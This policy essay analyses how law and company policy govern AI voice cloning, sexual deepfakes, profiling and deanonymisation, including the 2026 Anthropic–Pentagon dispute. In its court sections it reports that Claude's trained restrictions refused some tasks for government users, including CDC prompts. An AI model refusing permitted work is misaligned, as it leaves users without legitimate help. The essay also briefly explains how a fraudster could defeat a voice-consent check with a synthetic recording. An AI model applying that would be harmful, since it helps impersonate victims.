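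China regulates general cloning services more directly. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require companies that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent. The duty applies whether or not the service was built to copy anyone in particular. But the rules only require a prompt, which a fraudster can ignore, and they do little about a model running on someone's own computer.

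### Undressing tools

EU lawmakers took a broader approach to sexual fakes after the Grok episode. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material. A provider of a general-purpose system also breaks it if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. A user breaks the rule only by using the system for this purpose. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who led the negotiations, calls the result an "outright ban" on undressing apps in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, but for general-purpose systems it is closer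 to a duty to build safeguards.

| Rule | Products it covers | Would it cover a general voice cloner? |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Those made mainly to produce a particular person's likeness | Probably not |
| NO FAKES Act, as introduced | Those designed, useful or marketed mainly for unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people | No, unless the developer markets it that way |
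| EU ban on undressing tools | Those made for sexual fakes, and general systems that readily produce them and lack adequate safeguards | Possibly, but only because of sexual audio |

The EU ban in the last row covers audio as well as pictures, which may surprise developers of speech models. If someone can easily use an open voice model to generate sexual recordings of an identifiable person, its developer may need safeguards. It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate when users can remove them. During the negotiations, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. Under the final text, it matters whether misuse requires significant technical changes, which gives this view some support. But the text doesn't specify whether fine-tuning or deleting a filter is significant. Latvijas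 Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover the new prohibitions.

In Britain, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. That offence applies to users, but the government announced in January that it would also use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise supplying undressing tools. California changed its law in 2025 so that victims can sue people who knowingly or recklessly help others make sexual deepfakes. Companies that host or otherwise support an undressing service also risk liability if they continue after receiving evidence of what it does.

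### Publishing and removing copies

Most of the laws about likeness apply only once someone publishes a copy. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, sites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The duty covers only intimate visual material, so a victim cannot use it to remove a cloned voice or a fake picture of themselves at a political rally.

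The Danish government proposed a much wider right in 2025. Its amendment to copyright law would let anyone object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, even if the imitation is not sexual, commercial or misleading. Satire and parody would be exempt, and the right would last until 50 years after the imitated person's death.

Courts have also protected voices under older laws. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an American appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used a human soundalike. The decision covered only the distinctive voices of widely known professional singers. In 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's laws on likeness and consumer deception against Lovo, a company they said had obtained recordings of their voices under false pretences and sold clones.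 The judge also held that copyright does not protect a voice as such.

The Beijing Internet Court ruled on a similar case in 2024. A voice actor had made recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software company to create an AI voice. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not entitle it to license a copy of her voice. The court ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). The businesses that had later sold or used the voice without fault did not have to pay.

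In all three disputes, the defendants had copied a professional performer, and two involved recordings of the person who sued. They are therefore of little help in cases where a stranger copies a private person's voice from a short clip.

### A voicemail greeting and an open model

Suppose a company trains a general voice model on audiobooks from LibriVox, a free library whose volunteer readers place their recordings in the public domain, and then publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and gives the model a few seconds of a voicemail greeting from a woman who has never recorded an audiobook. He then phones her father in her voice to ask for money.

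The readers have some rights against the developer. In the EU, a reader who gives up copyright still has data protection rights, so the developer needs a legal basis for training. The readers chose to make their recordings public, which the EDPB treats as a sign that they could expect others to reuse them. But many recorded their books years before anyone could clone a voice from a short clip. The developer's position would be weak if it had done nothing to limit misuse, and limiting misuse is difficult with open weights.

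In Illinois, readers might also have a claim if the developer computed voiceprints from their recordings without written consent. Some training methods, including ZONOS3-Mini's, use speaker-recognition models, but a court would have to decide whether the numbers those models produce could identify a reader and so count as voiceprints.

None of this gives the woman a right against the developer, because the developer never had her data. Even if a regulator found the training unlawful, the weights might remain usable. The EDPB concludes in its opinion that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data. If the model is not anonymous, a company that builds a product on it should check whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully.

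Tennessee's tool clause probably does not reach the developer, and the NO FAKES Act as introduced would protect it. But the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, including open-source systems, to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A developer that publishes only weights might argue that it supplies a model and not a system, since the AI Act treats a model as a system only once someone adds parts such as a user interface. Even if the developer marked the output, the father would not hear the mark over the phone, and the stranger might be able to remove it.

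The stranger has committed fraud, or attempted fraud if the father does not pay, which is a crime whether or not the voice is artificial. In the United States, an automated call with a cloned voice may also break telephone law, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and calls using artificial voices generally require the recipient's prior consent. In the EU, the stranger would have no lawful basis for using the woman's greeting. The likeness laws add little because the relevant parts of the ELVIS Act, the NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal concern copies made available to the public, and this was a private call.

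The result changes if the stranger posts a fake recording of the woman making racist remarks. In Tennessee she could sue for the unauthorised use of her voice, and the Danish proposal would give her a similar claim. In most places she could also sue for defamation. A similar case occurred in Maryland in January 2024, when a high school's athletic director made a fake recording of its principal. The recording spread online, and the principal received threats. Prosecutors eventually obtained a four-month jail sentence for disrupting school operations, an offence that is not specific to AI.

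| Person or company | What existing law can reach | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Unlawful use of the readers' recordings, and failure to mark synthetic audio in the EU | The model's ability to copy the woman |
| A site that hosts the weights | A model made to copy one particular person, in Tennessee | A general cloner |
| The stranger | Fraud, and in some places publishing the woman's voice without permission | Making a clone in private without any further offence, outside data-protection law |
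| A site that hosts the fake recording | Illegal content reported to it, under the EU's Digital Services Act | Voice clones under the Take It Down Act |

The woman would have more rights if the stranger had used the older method of fine-tuning a model on recordings of her voice. In the EU, that model would count as her personal data, and she could ask a company that held it to delete it. Anyone who knowingly shared it without her permission could be liable under Tennessee's tool clause. Legislators wrote the tool clauses for models of particular people while developers were making such models unnecessary for copying voices. The stranger can now get an equally good copy from a general model and a short clip, without making a file that the EU or Tennessee rules above would cover.

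### Profiling and unmasking

None of the tool rules above covers profiling or deanonymisation. Distributing an agent made mainly to compile files on private individuals would not break the ELVIS Act, and the NO FAKES Act would not cover it either. The AI Act does ban one kind of profiling: using AI to predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, that they will commit a crime. That ban would not cover an agent that finds a woman's address and daily routine, because it makes no such prediction.

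General data-protection law covers much more of this activity. Under the GDPR, a file on a named person is personal data even if every fact in it was public, and a company that compiles one needs a legal basis and must usually tell the person. An individual's purely personal activity is exempt, but publishing the file normally isn't. The law is harder to enforce against a stalker who runs an agent at home, because the victim may never learn that the file exists. The GDPR also applies to data brokers that scrape only to supply data to others, although the EDPB's scraping guidelines don't cover them.

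For anonymous writers, the important question is whether their posts count as personal data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, the answer can depend on who holds the data. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026), for data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for example because identification would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the draft also adds identification by inference to the criteria regulators have used since 2014.

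Cheaper agents therefore bring more data under the law. Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify most of the Hacker News users it was tested on from summaries that left out their names, so a company could hardly call such summaries anonymous. It would have to protect them as personal data. This restricts companies that hold or publish text more than it restricts someone who tries to unmask an author.

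A few laws prohibit re-identification itself. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without permission from the organisation that de-identified it. Defences include preventing crime and acting in the public interest. California bans re-identifying patient records de-identified under federal health-privacy rules, with some exceptions. Both laws apply whether or not someone uses AI, but they suit released datasets, such as the hospital records that Sweeney matched to a voter list, better than a forum account whose owner chose a pseudonym. Nobody has de-identified that account's posts in the way the British offence describes.

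American law has regulated some files on individuals since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A company that sells reports for decisions about credit, jobs or housing must follow procedures to make them accurate, and people can see and dispute what it holds about them. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle a complaint that it had marketed profiles to employers without following these rules. The act usually wouldn't cover the same profile if it were sold to a curious neighbour.

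Other laws make personal information harder to get or punish people for misusing it. Since August 2026, data brokers registered in California have had to process deletion requests that residents submit once through a state website. This could remove some of the addresses an agent would otherwise find, but not those in news stories, public records or relatives' posts. In the Netherlands, it has been a crime since 2024 to obtain or share someone's identifying details in order to intimidate them. A stalker could break that law by compiling a file, even without publishing it, but prosecutors would have to prove the intent to intimidate. The company that supplied the agent would not be guilty merely because its product made the file easy to compile.

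## Should these capabilities be governed separately from other AI capabilities?

Existing law mostly punishes harmful uses of general tools rather than restricting the tools themselves. Whether that leaves a gap depends on how much person-targeted capabilities differ from other AI capabilities. Separate rules could, for example, set a threshold that delays a model's release, require services to check consent, or limit what people may do with the results. The reasons for adopting one of these rules are often poor reasons for adopting another.

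### Someone who could have been asked

Most of the dangerous abilities that AI developers test for threaten people who cannot be identified in advance. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the victims could be anyone, so there is nobody to ask for permission. A voice clone copies a particular person, who could have been asked, and whose answer helps separate good uses from bad ones. A rule requiring consent can block a fraudster while still allowing a patient to preserve their own voice, but no similar test exists for instructions on growing a virus.

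Harm to one person at a time also falls below the threshold at which companies treat a risk as serious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If voice fraud cost each victim $1,000, it would take 100 million victims to reach even $100 billion. The 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok posted in nine days would probably not count. But a company that delayed every model able to harm one person would never release anything, so these harms are a reason to add other safeguards rather than to lower the threshold.

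These abilities also take little computing power and are already widespread. Rules for the most advanced AI are based on the assumption that a dangerous ability appears first in the largest models, where a developer can catch it before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A voice cloner small enough to run on a phone takes far fewer to train. Supporters of separate rules can fairly conclude that the existing ones miss such models. However, a threshold applied at release would do little about an ability already available in models that anyone can download.

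### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework tracks an ability only if its dangers are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Voice cloning does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still bases its management of the most serious risks on this framework.

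The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar list and adds harmful manipulation, which concerns changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and earlier versions set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind listed cloning, face generation, deanonymisation or profiling as a separate category, and a policy about catastrophic risks has little scope to cover them.

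The companies deal with these capabilities in their usage policies instead. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid customers from using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic. They also forbid aggregating or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids collecting private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission. Google forbids tracking people without consent and impersonating someone to deceive.

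Much of this wording depends on the information being private or sensitive, so it is hard to apply to a file built from a woman's hobby posts. Every post was public, and only the agent's conclusions are sensitive. OpenAI's ban on aggregating comes closest to the mosaic theory, but it too requires the information to be private or sensitive to begin with.

Developers also write descriptions of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec required models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available somewhere online, which amounts to protecting practical obscurity. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan,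 as saying that this training makes Claude respect "values such as individual privacy and political freedom". Claude has to weigh such values against being helpful.

A safety framework can delay a model's release, while a customer who breaks a usage policy risks little more than losing an account. A policy also achieves little if the product doesn't enforce it. For example, xAI already banned pornographic depictions of real people when users began asking Grok to undress them. Companies could instead test for capabilities aimed at individuals and publish the results without tying them to a release decision, as OpenAI did for unauthorised voice generation in GPT-4o's system card.

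### Ordinary skills and honest users

Opponents of separate treatment argue that there is no distinct capability to govern. An assistant that can compile a report on a supplier from web pages can also compile one on the supplier's owner. A threshold for profiling ability would therefore apply to every capable general model.

This argument is weaker for faces and voices. A model can read text aloud very well without being able to imitate the speaker in an audio clip. OpenAI gave up very little by restricting GPT-4o to preset voices, whereas a model that couldn't connect facts from several pages would be much less useful.

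Honest users need these tools too. A journalist may link a politician to a company through scattered records, and a fraud investigator may show that one person is behind 40 fake accounts. Lermen, Chen and their colleagues had to build working agents to measure the danger. Requiring consent would not separate these users from stalkers, because a swindler will not agree to be investigated. Consent works well when voice cloning is used for patients who have lost their voice, provided they can still consent and have a recording to copy.

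Open-weight models are another reason for doubt, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Rules on companies might burden honest customers while determined offenders switch to open models. Such rules may still deter the many offenders who are less determined. The people who used Grok to undress women could have used an open image model, yet the number of images from Grok's account fell sharply once X restricted the function to paying users. Some may have moved to Grok's own app or other services, where nobody counted the images, so the total fell by an unknown amount.

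The broadest objection to separate rules is that the law should punish fraud, stalking or humiliation whatever tool the offender used. But punishing offenders works poorly when victims can't find out who targeted them, or that anyone did. The law also already regulates some tools. Since 1968, American federal law has banned devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secretly intercepting conversations, while leaving ordinary microphones alone. This precedent suits an undressing app or a model of one particular actress better than it suits a general language model, which, like an ordinary microphone, has many legitimate uses.

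### Four places to intervene

| Where | What it can stop | Who bears the burden | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Memorised faces and personal details | Developers, and users if the model gets worse | Supplying a clip, photograph or web page at run time |
| Model release | Free copying of a new model and removal of its safeguards | Researchers, small companies and anyone who needs software that runs offline | Using an open model that is already available |
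| Product checks, such as proof of consent | Casual misuse of hosted services | Every honest customer | Faking consent, or splitting a profiling task into harmless-looking steps |
| Rules on use | Conduct by people and institutions that somebody can identify | Mainly offenders, but also journalists and researchers if the rule is too broad | Hiding, working from abroad, or arguing that the rule doesn't cover the act |

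Controls on training data are the least effective controls for these capabilities, because the systems can usually get the information they need about a person at run time. Withholding a model can delay the spread of a capability. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 but did not release it, citing the risk of misuse. Sixteen months later, anyone could download F5-TTS, an open voice-cloning model trained in much the same way. Banks could use a delay of that length to stop relying on voices as proof of identity.

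Voice-cloning services vary widely in how they check that a customer has permission to copy a voice. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six services in 2025 and found that four only asked customers to tick a box saying they had the right to do so. A stronger check is to have the speaker read out a random sentence and compare that recording with the clip to be cloned. A fraudster could defeat this by having an open model read the sentence in the victim's voice, since clones can score as high as real recordings, or higher, on similarity to the speaker. The service would therefore also have to check that the recording is live and not synthetic.

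Even a check like that stops people who want a quick result and no trouble, and it takes a patient about a minute. Profiling has no comparable check. A service could ask customers why they want a file on someone, but it couldn't verify their answers. Rules on use therefore matter most for profiling, and they require a clear definition of the forbidden act and a way to detect breaches.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

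A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested such a rule. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

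On 26 February, Amodei (2026) defended the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI can automatically assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life at massive scale, and that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up.

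This applies the mosaic theory to a government customer, though the word "innocuous" is doubtful after *Chatrie*, which recognised that even one trip can be private. Amodei's point about scale is stronger, because analysts could always have studied one person's purchased records but not everyone's.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The serious argument behind the accusation is that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction.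 The Pentagon also maintained that a contract didn't need to bar mass surveillance of Americans because law and policy already did.

Outside experts quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* were similarly divided. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law, but thought the lack of clear rules bred distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-intentioned, should write these rules.

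On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, and he made the designation formal in early March.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The terms, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the military use its system for "all lawful purposes", but not for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this wording left out location and browsing records that anyone can buy. On 2 March the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Military intelligence agencies such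 as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

The new clause is broader than Anthropic's restriction in that it isn't limited to mass surveillance, so it could protect one woman from a curious officer. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could undercut it. An analyst who searches a purchased dataset for foreign agents also processes Americans' records, without deliberately tracking any of them. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as allowing whatever the law allows.

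OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had, because it runs the system on cloud servers with its own filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions for the Pentagon were only contractual, and that the company could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower.

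A supplier that can check how its customer behaves has more power over that customer. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic having that kind of power, but it accepted OpenAI's arrangement, possibly because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" as the starting point and Anthropic had not.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found no real basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

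On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

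The difference comes partly from the laws. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The judges also emphasised different restrictions. Lin looked mainly at the contract, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the appeals court looked mainly at Claude's training, which can make it refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. In one case Lin discussed, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

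Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. At the May hearing, she had seen no "evidence of maliciousness" in Anthropic's conduct, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

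Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to profile Americans from purchased data. Anthropic's refusal did not settle the question either, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. By May, the Pentagon had deals with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Ending such a practice requires a rule that binds the customer, since a supplier can only refuse to take part.

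### What the government can buy

Such a rule would have to cover data that agencies buy. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* limit the government when it compels a company to hand over location data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies do not think these limits apply when they buy similar data on the open market.

The purchases are well documented, though their full extent is not. A brief supporting Anthropic, attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), cites a 2021 Defense Intelligence Agency memo. The agency had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.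 This closely resembles the geofence search in *Chatrie*, except that the agency pays a broker instead of serving a warrant on Google.

A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that agencies treated purchased data as "publicly available information". That label is misleading because the people tracked in phone location data did not publish their movements, and hardly anyone could look them up without paying a broker. The records often don't include names, but a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link to a person, and AI can do this for thousands of phones at once.

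There are reasons to let agencies buy some of these records. Bang and Gallagher note in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that they can provide valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. A ban that covered only government purchases would also leave the same records on sale to private buyers, including people who want to expose a priest or find a former partner.

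Current rules leave most of the decision to the agencies. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data but lets each agency judge which datasets qualify. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. Similar bills were still pending when Just Security published its analysis in July 2026.

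Anthropic's limits on government use of Claude show why a company's policy is a poor substitute for a statute. Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that the company agreed to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to let it analyse bulk commercial data on Americans. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, calls this ironic, because the foreign-intelligence material also includes Americans' communications, which agencies can search without a warrant. The distinction may be defensible, since Congress authorised the foreign-intelligence programme and placed it under court supervision. But Americans had no say in Anthropic's policy, and the company could change it.

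### Copying people and finding things out about them

Person-targeted capabilities may not belong in one category. Cloning a voice and depicting a face imitate a person, while profiling and deanonymisation reveal something about them. The distinction depends on the output, so face recognition, which starts from a likeness but produces a name, belongs with profiling.

Consent should usually decide whether a model may imitate someone. The person is identifiable, the question is simple, and a refusal does little harm to most other people. The main exceptions are satire, news and history, which existing and proposed likeness laws already try to protect. A service can restrict imitation without becoming much worse at anything else, because the skill is fairly separable from a model's other capabilities. Separate rules for products that imitate people therefore make sense, even though some of them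 will not work on open models.

Consent is the wrong test for much profiling, because journalism and policing both depend on finding out things people would rather hide. Who wants the information and for what purpose matter more, in line with the theory of contextual integrity. The law can require police to get a judge's approval, require data brokers to delete records, and punish stalkers. None of these rules requires defining profiling ability or setting a threshold for it. Most would be worth having even if people still compiled profiles by hand, though cheap AI agents make them more urgent.

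The division is not perfect. A model that imitates a Reddit user's style may also reveal that it recognises them, and some crimes need both kinds of output. A fraudster who calls a father in his daughter's voice has to know that he has a daughter, what she sounds like and what his number is. If companies and police record this only as voice cloning, they will miss the disclosure of the family's details, which a consent check could not have prevented.
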